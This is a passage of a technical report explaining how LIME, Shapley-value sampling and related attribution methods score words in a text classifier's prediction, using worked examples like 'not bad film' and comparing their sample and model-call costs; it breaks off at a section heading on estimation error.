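# LIME, SampleShapley and HEDGE: how many model calls it takes to explain a text model's prediction

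## What do these methods compute, and why can they not test every subset of words?

A text classifier is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for each of several labels. A sentiment classifier for film reviews, for instance, returns the probabilities that a review is POSITIVE and that it is NEGATIVE. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a particular review got a probability of 0.8. An attribution method is one way to explain a prediction. It gives each word in the text an attribution score, a number for how much the word contributed to the prediction.

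People often want an explanation when a model's prediction is wrong. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a negative review, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", for which a classifier gives NEGATIVE a probability of only 0.18. Attribution scores could show whether "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling", or whether the error came from a word that should carry no sentiment.

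LIME, SampleShapley and HEDGE all compute their scores by running the classifier on copies of the text with some words missing and recording how the probability changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko published SampleShapley, which much of the literature calls Shapley Value Sampling, in 2010 for classifiers in general. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Chen and colleagues published HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation) in 2020. They designed it for text, and it scores phrases as well as words.

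LIME, SampleShapley and HEDGE belong to a large family of methods that explain a model by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 such methods and describes each by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to track, and how to summarize the results, for example as one score per feature. In this report, the tracked output is always the probability of one label.

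### Masks, coalitions and the value function

Take the invented text "not bad film". A mask is a list of zeros and ones saying which words to keep, so the mask 1 0 1 keeps "not" and "film". The subset of words that a mask keeps is a coalition, a term from game theory. The value function v(S) is the rule that gives the classifier's output when only the words in coalition S remain. Three words make eight coalitions, and an invented classifier returns these values:

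| Mask (not, bad, film) | Text that remains | v(S), probability of POSITIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no words | 0.5 |
| 1 0 0 | not | 0.4 |
| 0 1 0 | bad | 0.1 |
| 0 0 1 | film | 0.5 |
| 1 1 0 | not bad | 0.8 |
| 1 0 1 | not film | 0.4 |
| 0 1 1 | bad film | 0.1 |
| 1 1 1 | not bad film | 0.8 |

A word's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when the word is added to it. "Not" contributes −0.1 when added to the empty text (0.4 minus 0.5) and +0.7 when added to "bad" (0.8 minus 0.1). The rest of the discussion is about which marginal contributions to look at and how to average them.

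The table does not show what the model receives when a word is absent. A neural network has no switch for ignoring a word, so somebody has to choose. The simplest option is to delete the word and close the gap, which makes the text shorter. Another is padding, which keeps the word's position but puts a meaningless placeholder token there. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses padding and describes it as common practice. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) also tests similar options, such as zeroing the word's numerical representation and switching off the network's attention to it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, a mask token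 and zeroed attention instead of picking one.

The third option is to replace the absent word with another word, either drawn from a dataset or generated by a language model from the words still present. The usual argument for this is that classifiers can behave erratically on broken text. With replacement, v(S) becomes an average over many possible fillings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a fixed stand-in takes one model evaluation per coalition. Averaging over ten fillings takes ten evaluations per coalition, plus the work of producing the fillings.

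*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives an example of how much the choice of filler words can change a word's measured contribution. A fine-tuned BERT classifier labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Measuring what "plot" adds to the coalition "is fun but" requires filling the remaining gaps with other words. In one draw, the filled text was "practice is fun but brief", with a NEGATIVE probability of 0.51, and replacing "practice" with "plot" lowered this to 0.03. In another draw, replacing "script" with "plot" in "script is fun but vague" lowered the probability from 0.82 to 0.71. The marginal contribution of "plot" was therefore −0.48 in one draw and −0.11 in the other. Both draws have "plot" pushing the prediction away from NEGATIVE, but Lu's reference ranking places it second, after "confusing", for its push towards NEGATIVE, so neither draw is much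 use on its own.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out turns v into scores with the fewest classifier runs. It removes each word from the full text, one at a time, and records the drop in v. "Not" scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, "bad" scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and "film" scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A text of n words needs n + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each removal.

Each score correctly measures how removing one word from this exact text changes the prediction. But the scores are poor measures of each word's share of the prediction, because the three add up to 1.1, while the whole text raised the probability by only 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8.

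The excess comes from the interaction between "not" and "bad", which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Alone, "not" moves the probability by −0.1 and "bad" by −0.4. Together they move it by +0.3, so the interaction is 0.3 − (−0.1 − 0.4) = 0.8. Removing either word removes the whole interaction, so leave-one-out counts it twice, once in the score for "not" (−0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7) and once in the score for "bad" (−0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4).

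Redundant words produce the opposite error. Suppose a review contains "great" and "wonderful", and the probability is 0.5 with neither word and 0.9 with either or both. Removing just one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, and a reader would conclude that the two most positive words in the review had no effect.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Attribution methods borrow it by treating the words as players and the classifier's output as the proceeds. For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

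φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of word i to S. The first is a weight, and for three words it comes to 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one word and 1/3 when S has two. For "not" this gives

φ(not) = 1/3 × (−0.1) + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × (−0.1) + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.3

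with the four terms standing for the empty text, "bad", "film" and "bad film".

The weights are easier to understand from an equivalent form of the formula, which *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) takes as the definition. This form adds the words to an empty text one at a time, records how much each word changes the probability, and averages each word's changes over every possible order. The order determines only when each word is added, and the words keep their usual places in the text. The weight of a coalition is the share of orders in which exactly those words are added before word i.

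| Order of arrival | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.3 because every order starts at the empty text, which has a score of 0.5, and ends at the full text, which has a score of 0.8. The averages therefore also add up to 0.3.

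That adding-up property, called efficiency, is the first of four axioms that Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) set out for language applications in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*. It requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. Symmetry requires equal scores for two words that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a word that never changes the output, such as "film" here. Additivity requires a word's score for the sum of two classifiers' outputs to equal the sum of its scores for each classifier. The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets all four axioms. Covert and colleagues show that leave-one-out meets all of them except efficiency.

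In this example, the Shapley value splits the interaction of 0.8 equally between the two words. "Not" gets −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. In the "great" and "wonderful" review, each word gets 0.2, which seems a fair description of two words with the same function.

The score of 0 for "bad" is harder to accept, because "bad" moves the probability by 0.4 in every order, up in half of them and down in the other half. "Film" also scores 0, but it never moves the probability. One score per word cannot show this difference. The axioms make the division consistent, but the scores still don't fully describe what the classifier does. Keeping interactions visible is a good reason to score phrases too.

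The scores also depend on how absent words are handled. If the classifier returned 0.2 for the empty text instead of 0.5, with the other seven values unchanged, the total to be shared would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the Shapley values would become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. "Film" would then have a positive score, although its effect when added to other words is the same as before. Leave-one-out scores would not change, because they never use the empty text. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns about the same sensitivity in tabular data, where using zero, the mean or the median as the reference value can give different attributions. Two studies that both report "Shapley values" may therefore have computed different quantities, so readers should check how each removed words before comparing them.

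### How fast the cost grows

A three-word text has eight coalitions. Each additional word doubles the number, so a text of n words has 2^n coalitions. The table below assumes a classifier that handles 1,000 altered texts a second.

| Words | Coalitions | Time for all coalitions | Runs for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 21 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 12 days | 31 |
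| 50 | about 1.13 quadrillion | 36,000 years | 51 |

A machine a thousand times as fast could test every subset of a text only about ten words longer in the same time. Some set-ups also run fewer than 1,000 copies a second. Yang and colleagues needed 123 seconds to run a BERT classifier on 8,000 masked copies of a restaurant review using one A100 graphics processor, or about 65 copies a second. At that speed, testing every subset of a 20-word text takes about four and a half hours.

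One cannot skip most of the coalitions and still get the exact answer unless one knows something about the classifier. The formula for each word gives all 2^n values a nonzero weight, so any unmeasured value could change the result. Covert and colleagues make the same point about LIME, whose full objective also covers all subsets, even though everyone who runs it uses only a small selection of them.

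However, the weights are very unequal. In a 20-word text, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20 in each word's score, while a single coalition of ten words has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million. Leaving out one such ten-word coalition can shift a score by less than a millionth. This is partly why a fairly small random sample can still give a usable estimate.

Prior knowledge about a classifier can also greatly reduce the number of runs. If its output were known to be a sum of single-word effects and pairwise interactions, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network, running it on every subset of at most two words would be enough. A 20-word text would then need 211 runs instead of about a million.

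### What is known about exact computation

The argument about unmeasured values applies to someone who can only run the classifier and look at its output. For some models, someone who can read all the parameters can use a cleverer algorithm. Complexity theory has a number of results about which models allow this.

The early result comes from *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994), which first considers a game whose players are the nodes of a graph, where a coalition is worth the total weight of the edges inside it. The Shapley value is easy to compute here because each player gets half the weight of every edge that touches it, just as "not" and "bad" each got half of their interaction. The paper then considers weighted majority games, where each player has a positive integer weight and a coalition is worth 1 if it holds more than half of the total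 weight and 0 otherwise. It proves that computing the Shapley value for these games is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. No known algorithm does that in polynomial time.

The proof is short, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose four players have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth player with weight 1 joins them. The total is 11, so a coalition needs at least 6 to win. The fifth player turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if the coalition already holds exactly 5, which can happen in two ways, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The Shapley formula gives each of these coalitions a weight of 1/30, so the fifth player's Shapley value is 2/30. Computing that value therefore reveals how many subsets of the original weights sum to exactly half their total, and counting such subsets for an arbitrary list of numbers is a #P-complete problem. Yang and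 colleagues cite this article for the general statement that computing Shapley values is NP-hard. The theorem is narrower than that statement, since it concerns one family of games, but also stronger, since counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

A weighted majority game is effectively a classifier that adds up word weights and applies a threshold, so it is unsurprising that Shapley values are also hard to compute for some machine learning models. Van den Broeck and colleagues study the version in which v(S) is an average over the possible values of the absent features, assuming that the features are independent. They show that, for any model, computing the Shapley values is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. This is easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression (a linear model with its output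 squeezed into the range from 0 to 1) and for networks with sigmoid units.

Deletion and padding do not average over absent features, but computing Shapley values can be hard even without that averaging. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when absent features get a single fixed replacement, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for sigmoid networks unless P equals co-NP, which few theorists believe. The proof uses a network that imitates a weighted majority game, so the Shapley value shows whether a given player ever affects the outcome. For decision trees and linear regression, the computation still takes polynomial time.

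*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Computing exact SHAP values for these networks is tractable if their width is fixed, but remains hard if only their depth is fixed. This result may help in designing networks that are easier to explain, but it offers little help in explaining an existing language model, which is ordinarily wide and not binarized.

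These theorems don't rule out computing exact values for a short text. Twelve words make 4,096 coalitions, which take about four seconds at 1,000 a second, so it is sensible to run them all. The theorems describe worst cases as inputs grow, and they apply to exact values, not estimates.

### Counting cost in model calls

Because these methods all estimate, papers report how many samples they used, but "sample" has several meanings. In SampleShapley, a sample is one random word order. In LIME and KernelSHAP (a 2017 method that estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model), it is one masked text. Lu's "sampling instances" are different fillings for the same coalition. Yang and colleagues use the word for masks, word orders and the 500 reviews they test on.

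Comparing KernelSHAP and SampleShapley at equal numbers of samples would be close to meaningless, because a sample takes many more classifier runs in SampleShapley. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) count one run per sample for KernelSHAP. In SampleShapley, each sample is an order of the features, and they count md + 1 runs for m orders and d features, since each order adds the features one at a time. On a 100-word review, 25 samples therefore take 25 runs with KernelSHAP and 2,501 with SampleShapley. In Yang and colleagues' timings on restaurant reviews, 25 samples took 1.9 seconds per review with KernelSHAP and 184 seconds with SampleShapley.

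A fairer unit is the model call, which is one run of the explained model on one altered text. Leave-one-out on 20 words takes 21 model calls, and the exact Shapley value takes 1,048,576. Yang and colleagues identify the number of model evaluations as the main performance bottleneck, so the number of calls is a reasonable but imperfect measure of running time. A call takes longer on a long text than on a short one, and deleting words shortens the text while padding does not. The count also leaves out the running time of any language model that writes replacement words.

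## How does LIME turn masked texts into word scores, and how many does it need?

LIME fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the classifier's outputs on masked texts and uses each word's coefficient as its attribution score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. Most people run it through the Python package lime, which departs from the paper in some details that affect the scores. *LIME with code*, a Korean-language blog post, reproduces the package's steps for text line by line.

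### From masks to scores

By default, the lime package treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, so a mask that removes "good" removes every "good" in the text. Its documentation recommends changing this only for classifiers that use word order, as most now do. With the setting changed, each position gets its own score, and the package replaces a removed word with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. This changes the value function, and such an odd string may itself affect a neural model's prediction.

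To make a masked text, LIME first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all equally likely, and then picks which words at random. A 20-word text is therefore as likely to lose one word as ten. If LIME instead flipped a coin for each word, only about one in 52,000 masked versions of that text would be missing exactly one word.

LIME then runs the classifier on every masked text. The original text counts as the first sample, so 5,000 samples take 5,000 model calls, 4,999 of them on masked texts.

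Each sample gets a weight for its closeness to the original. The distance D is the cosine distance between the sample's mask and a mask of all ones, which works out at one minus the square root of the share of words kept. The weight, or kernel, is

π = exp( −D² / (2 × 0.25²) )

To compute a text's weight, the code multiplies the distance by 100, applies a kernel of width 25 and takes the square root of the result. The paper's formula has no square root, so at the same width it would give a text with half its words deleted a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50.

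| Share of words removed | Distance D | Weight at the default width |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

Next, LIME picks the words to show. Ribeiro and colleagues used Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The package shows ten words by default, which it chooses by fitting a regression to all the words and keeping those with the largest coefficients. If the user asks for six or fewer, it instead adds words to the surrogate one at a time.

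Finally, LIME fits the surrogate to the chosen words by minimizing

Σ π(i) × [ v(S(i)) − β(0) − Σ β(j) z(i,j) ]² + λ Σ β(j)²

The outer sum runs over the samples. S(i) is the coalition that sample i keeps, z(i,j) is 1 if sample i keeps word j and 0 if not, and β(j) is the score of word j. The last term penalizes large scores, which makes this a ridge regression. The package sets λ to 1, so with thousands of samples at ordinary weights, the penalty has little effect on the scores.

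The choice of which words the surrogate includes affects their scores, because a mask that keeps one word probably removed few words overall and so kept the others too. If the surrogate leaves a word out, the scores of the remaining words include part of its effect. In a long text with equal weights and ten words shown, each of the ten scores includes about a twelfth of the omitted words' total effect. If that total is 0.12, each score rises by about 0.01.

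### The kernel changes what LIME estimates

It is natural to think of the kernel as a way to reduce noise from distant samples. But it also changes the values that the scores settle on with unlimited samples. The text "not bad film" from the previous section is small enough to check this by hand:

| Masks and weights | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight masks, equal weights | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
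| All eight masks, default kernel | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Only the full text and single deletions | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The package's own draws and kernel, many samples | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.14 |

Equal weights give the Shapley values here only because the example has no interaction among three or more words. If only the full text and the single deletions have weight, the surrogate fits their four outputs exactly with its four coefficients and gives the leave-one-out scores. The default kernel falls between these two weightings. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression with weights that make the Shapley values the target for any classifier.

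The last row shows the scores a user of the package would get. "Film" has a clearly negative score there, although it never changes the output. The package always removes at least one word when it samples, so the full text appears only once among 5,000 samples. A third of the draws remove all three words and have almost no weight, so the scores depend mostly on the texts of one or two words. Of these, "not bad" has the highest probability, and it lacks "film".

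This error shrinks in longer texts, where a sample missing one word is nearly the full text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) studied a classifier that returns 1 if certain words are all present and 0 otherwise. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, they showed that, for a wide kernel, LIME's scores for all the other words shrink in inverse proportion to the number of distinct words.

Their formulas also show how interactions between words affect LIME scores in long texts. When the output depends on two words being present together, a very wide kernel gives each word half of the interaction, as the Shapley value does. The default width gives each word about 0.63 of it, so the scores still count some of the interaction twice, though much less than leave-one-out scores do.

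The kernel width can change a score's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 10 in the package's units and a positive score above 20. They knew of no principled way to choose the width. The documentation of eli5, another Python package with a version of LIME, also warns that a different neighbourhood size can give opposite explanations. Running more samples doesn't fix this, because the correct scores depend on the width.

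### How far 5,000 samples go

The lime library uses 5,000 samples by default for text, according to its documentation. eli5 has the same default, and ferret, a library for comparing explanation methods, sets a maximum of 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their own experiments. They report that with 5,000 samples, a laptop could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds. A neural network can take much longer. Yang and colleagues measured a speed of 65 masked texts a second for BERT, and at that rate 5,000 samples take about 77 seconds.

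For a text of 20 distinct words, 5,000 samples equal about 0.5% of the 1,048,576 coalitions, but LIME covers fewer than that because it draws some masks repeatedly. One draw in 20 removes every word, so about 250 of the 5,000 calls run the model on the same empty text, and another 250 are spread over the 20 texts with one word removed. On average, only about 4,000 of the texts are different. Storing and reusing the outputs would save about a fifth of the calls without changing the scores. A text of ten distinct words has only 1,024 coalitions, so it would take fewer calls to run each one once and weight it by how often LIME would have drawn it.

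Such a small share of the coalitions can be enough because the surrogate for 20 words has only 21 unknowns, the 20 scores and the constant β(0). If the classifier's output really were a sum of separate word effects, 21 well-chosen calls would determine all of them. The other calls average out whatever the sum does not capture. In a long text at the default width, the standard error of a score is roughly 2.9 times the surrogate's typical error divided by the square root of the number of samples. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.1, the standard error is 0.01 after 800 samples and 0.004 after 5,000. It does not depend on the total number of coalitions. A word with a score of 0.2 will stay ahead of one with 0.1, but two words whose scores differ by 0.002 can still swap places at 5,000 samples.

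More samples do not help the surrogate capture interactions between words, because it has no term for them. For "not bad film", the equal-weight surrogate predicts 0.6 for any text with "not" and 0.3 for any text without it. All eight predictions are off by 0.2, including the one for the full text, where the model's actual output is 0.8. The surrogate accounts for only 36% of the variation in the outputs. The package returns this share, called R², with every explanation, and it is worth checking before trusting the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

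The LIME paper mainly tested faithfulness on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any review, so that it was known which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words on both review datasets. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words when there are few of them, even where leave-one-out would miss them. It is weaker evidence about how well LIME explains a neural network that uses every word and its position.

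### What the theory establishes for text

Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg published the first theoretical analysis of LIME in 2020. The analysis covered tabular data and linear models, and they soon extended it to other models and to a version of LIME close to the released code. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, this work confirmed several good properties of LIME but also found that some settings make it cancel out a feature that the model uses.

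Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis follows the text package closely, except that it doesn't select words. They prove that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and give a formula for those values. The formula is linear in the model, so the scores for the sum of two classifiers are the sums of the scores for each. A classifier that only checks whether one word is present gets the ideal explanation, a score of 1 for that word and 0 for the rest.

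The analysis also covers linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives rare words more weight. For these classifiers, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the word's actual contribution to the output. This happens because TF-IDF rescales every text's vector to the same length, so deleting some words increases the values of the others. LIME therefore ranks the words correctly but makes all the scores too large. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel, but its predictions closely matched 100 runs of LIME at the default settings.

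The same work includes a bound on the number of samples that guarantees scores close to their final values. For d distinct words and a kernel width ν (0.25 by default), the main term is

d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) / ε²

where ε is the error one is willing to accept. For 20 words at the default width, this exceeds 10^80 samples. Mardaoui and Garreau concede that the number becomes unreasonable for long texts or narrow kernels. The bound gives a number that is always enough, and their own experiments show that far fewer can do. It is a proof that LIME converges, and nobody should use it to choose a sample size.

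### Narrow kernels and GLIME

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that weighting the samples can make LIME more sensitive to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought it made LIME fairly robust. Tan and colleagues explained image classifiers, where the features are patches of the image. They measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two top-20 lists share divided by the number that appear in either. LIME reached only about 0.4 with over 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 patches. The runs agreed better without the weights.

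This happened because nearly all the samples had almost no weight. Tan and colleagues used L2 distance with a width of 0.25, which gives a sample with one missing patch a weight of e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth. With ten of 20 patches missing, the weight is about 10^(−70). The sum of weighted errors is then so small that the penalty on large scores dominates the fit and pulls every score towards zero. Any ranking that remains depends mostly on the few samples that happened to be close to the original.

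LIME's default settings for text do not produce such extreme weights. With cosine distance and the text package's way of drawing masks, the average sample weight for a long text is about 0.5. By a standard formula, 5,000 samples weighted this way are worth about 3,300 equally weighted ones. The lime documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images too, so the extreme weights are not the default there either. Tan and colleagues set L2 distance explicitly, as the original paper recommends.

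Their remedy is to build the closeness into the drawing of samples. If LIME draws each mask with a probability proportional to its old probability times its weight, every sample can count equally and the scores settle on the same values. For the L2 kernel with width σ, this means keeping each feature independently with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)). Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. They prove these bounds, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor:

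| Method | Samples that suffice for error ε |
|---|---|
| LIME with coin-flip masks | d⁹ × 2^(8d) × e^(8/σ²) / ε² |
| GLIME-Binomial | d⁵ × e^(4/σ²) / ε² |

They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. The bounds alone cannot prove this, because each gives a number of samples that is enough, and LIME may need far fewer. For 20 features, the first bound contains a factor of 2^160, although only 2^20 different masks exist. Even the second bound, at a width of 1, is more than 100 million samples.

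In GLIME's image experiments, its scores were stable after 200 to 400 samples. However, at a kernel width of 0.25, the formula keeps each patch with a probability of 0.9999999. If the formula is applied as written, a run of 1,024 samples on 20 patches would almost always consist of 1,024 copies of the unaltered image. Runs would then agree with one another but provide no information about the classifier. Agreement between GLIME-Binomial runs was highest at this width, at 0.998 for 1,024 samples, and fell to 0.661 at a width of 5. The results for wider kernels are more informative, and they show a smaller advantage over LIME.

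Tan and colleagues also tested GLIME-Binomial on 100 IMDb film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It was more stable than LIME at every width and sample size, especially at narrow widths. At a width of 0.25, LIME's surrogate explained almost none of the variation. That would be surprising with the text package's kernel, so Tan and colleagues probably used the image kernel here too. Someone using LIME on text with the default kernel can still draw the number of removed words in proportion to the kernel weight, as GLIME-Binomial does. Going by the 3,300 figure, this should cut the number of calls by about a third.

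### Choosing the number and placement of samples

Before the first model call, GLIME sets how it will draw masks. Other methods determine during the run how many samples to take or which ones. S-LIME, which Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang published in 2021, uses a hypothesis test to determine how many samples a stable explanation needs. Tan and colleagues note that the added stability takes substantially more computing time. This is expected, because when several words in a text are nearly equal in importance, it takes many samples to separate them.

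BayesLIME, also from 2021, replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, so each score comes with a range of plausible values, such as 0.05 to 0.15. A user can look at the range and decide whether to make more model calls. The range covers uncertainty from the small number of samples and the scatter around the linear fit. It does not show how the scores would change with another kernel width or another way of removing words.

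BayesLIME can also use its uncertainty to choose samples. As Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) describe in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, it draws a pool of candidate masks and runs the classifier on those where the surrogate's prediction is least certain. If every mask so far has either kept both "not" and "bad" or removed both, the results don't show each word's separate effect, so BayesLIME gives high priority to a mask that removes only one of them.

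Chugh and colleagues object that this rule ignores how far a candidate is from the original. Their own method, EAGLE, multiplies the uncertainty by the kernel weight and picks the masks with the largest

π(z) × zᵀVz

where z is the candidate mask and V is the matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty about the scores. They prove that, for a linear surrogate, this choice gives the largest expected gain in information from the next call. In their experiments EAGLE starts with 10 random samples and then repeatedly takes the best 10 from a pool of 1,000 candidates, up to 500 calls.

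They also derive a sample bound of order (d + log(1/δ)) / (κε²), where d is the number of features, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and κ measures how evenly the samples cover all the features. The bound grows at least as fast as d², although they describe it as linear in d. This is because the proof assumes that each sample, written as a vector, has a length of at most 1, which means κ cannot exceed 1/d. The proof also assumes that the classifier's outputs are a linear function plus random noise, so it ignores the interactions between features that cause most of the difficulty in text.

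The experiments covered four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with 50 inputs from each. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the top five features in repeated runs:

| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Magic | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
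| MNIST | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

EAGLE was more stable than LIME on all six datasets, though only slightly on COMPAS. BayesLIME's choice of samples made little difference on the tabular data. GLIME did worse than LIME on every dataset except ImageNet, where Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments, so its advantage does not seem to extend to other kinds of data.

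EAGLE needed 310 to 390 calls to reduce the uncertainty about the scores as much as BayesLIME did with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. But choosing the samples takes time. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 calls took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 8.2 with EAGLE and 14.6 with BayesLIME. At 65 calls a second, a BERT classifier could process more than 500 additional masked texts in the time EAGLE spends choosing samples.

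For text, most of that time may be avoidable. The matrix V depends on the masks tried so far and their weights but not on the classifier's outputs, so EAGLE would choose equally good masks without running the classifier. Every text with 20 distinct words has the same possible masks and the same kernel weights. One could compute a good list of masks once for each text length and reuse it for every text and every classifier. Chugh and colleagues did not test EAGLE on text, so it is unknown whether such a list would beat LIME's random draws.

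## How does SampleShapley average over word orders, and how many orders does it need?

SampleShapley estimates each word's Shapley value by averaging the word's marginal contributions over some randomly drawn orders instead of all of them. More orders bring the scores closer to the exact Shapley values, which are fixed once one chooses how to remove words. SampleShapley doesn't need a kernel width, which LIME's scores depend on and nobody knows how to choose.

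Mann and Shapley sampled orders in 1960 to solve voting games based on the US electoral college, according to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) gave a version of the method for cooperative games in general. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) adapted it to classifiers.

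For a text of n words, the procedure is:

1. Draw an order of the words at random, with all orders equally likely.
2. Start from the empty text and add the words one at a time in that order, running the classifier after each addition.
3. Record how much the output changed when each word joined.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each word's recorded changes.

In the "not bad film" example, suppose SampleShapley first draws the order "bad, film, not" and then "not, film, bad". "Not" contributes +0.7 in the first order and −0.1 in the second, "bad" contributes −0.4 and then +0.4, and "film" contributes 0 both times. The averages are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for both "bad" and "film", which happen to be the exact Shapley values.

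In *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, Saavedra-Nieves (2022) describes this estimator as unbiased and consistent. Unbiased means the scores are right on average over many runs, and consistent means the error shrinks towards zero as m grows. The scores from any single run also satisfy the efficiency axiom exactly, however few orders the run uses.

### Two ways to count the calls

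Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm scores one word at a time. For each draw, it picks a random word order, runs the classifier on the words before the target word, and runs it again with the target word added. With m draws for each of n words, this takes 2mn model calls.

A walk through the whole order takes only n + 1 calls, about half as many for the same number of contributions, because it uses most outputs twice, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. If removed words leave nothing or a fixed placeholder, every walk also starts and ends with the same two texts, which need only one call each. For 20 words and 100 contributions per word, the totals are:

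| Procedure | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Separate draws for each word | 4,000 |
| Walks, n + 1 calls each | 2,100 |
| Walks, running the empty and full texts only once | 1,902 |
| Walks, storing and reusing every output | about 1,690 |

The last saving comes mostly from texts with one word kept or one word removed. There are only 20 of each, and 100 walks visit each kind 100 times. Otherwise, the number of model calls is proportional to the number of orders, so a claim like "SampleShapley needs 200 times as many calls as HEDGE" is true only for a particular number of orders.

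Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that using one order for all the words does not change any word's error bound. But it does change how the words' errors relate to each other, which matters for rankings. In every order, either "not" or "bad" gets the whole interaction of 0.8, so a run that overrates "not" underrates "bad" by the same amount. The difference between their contributions has a standard deviation of 0.8 in walks and 0.57 in separate draws. Walks therefore need twice as many contributions to compare these two words equally well, which cancels their saving in model calls. This is the worst case, and walks keep their full advantage for words that don't interact.

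### The error depends on the spread, not on the number of orders that exist

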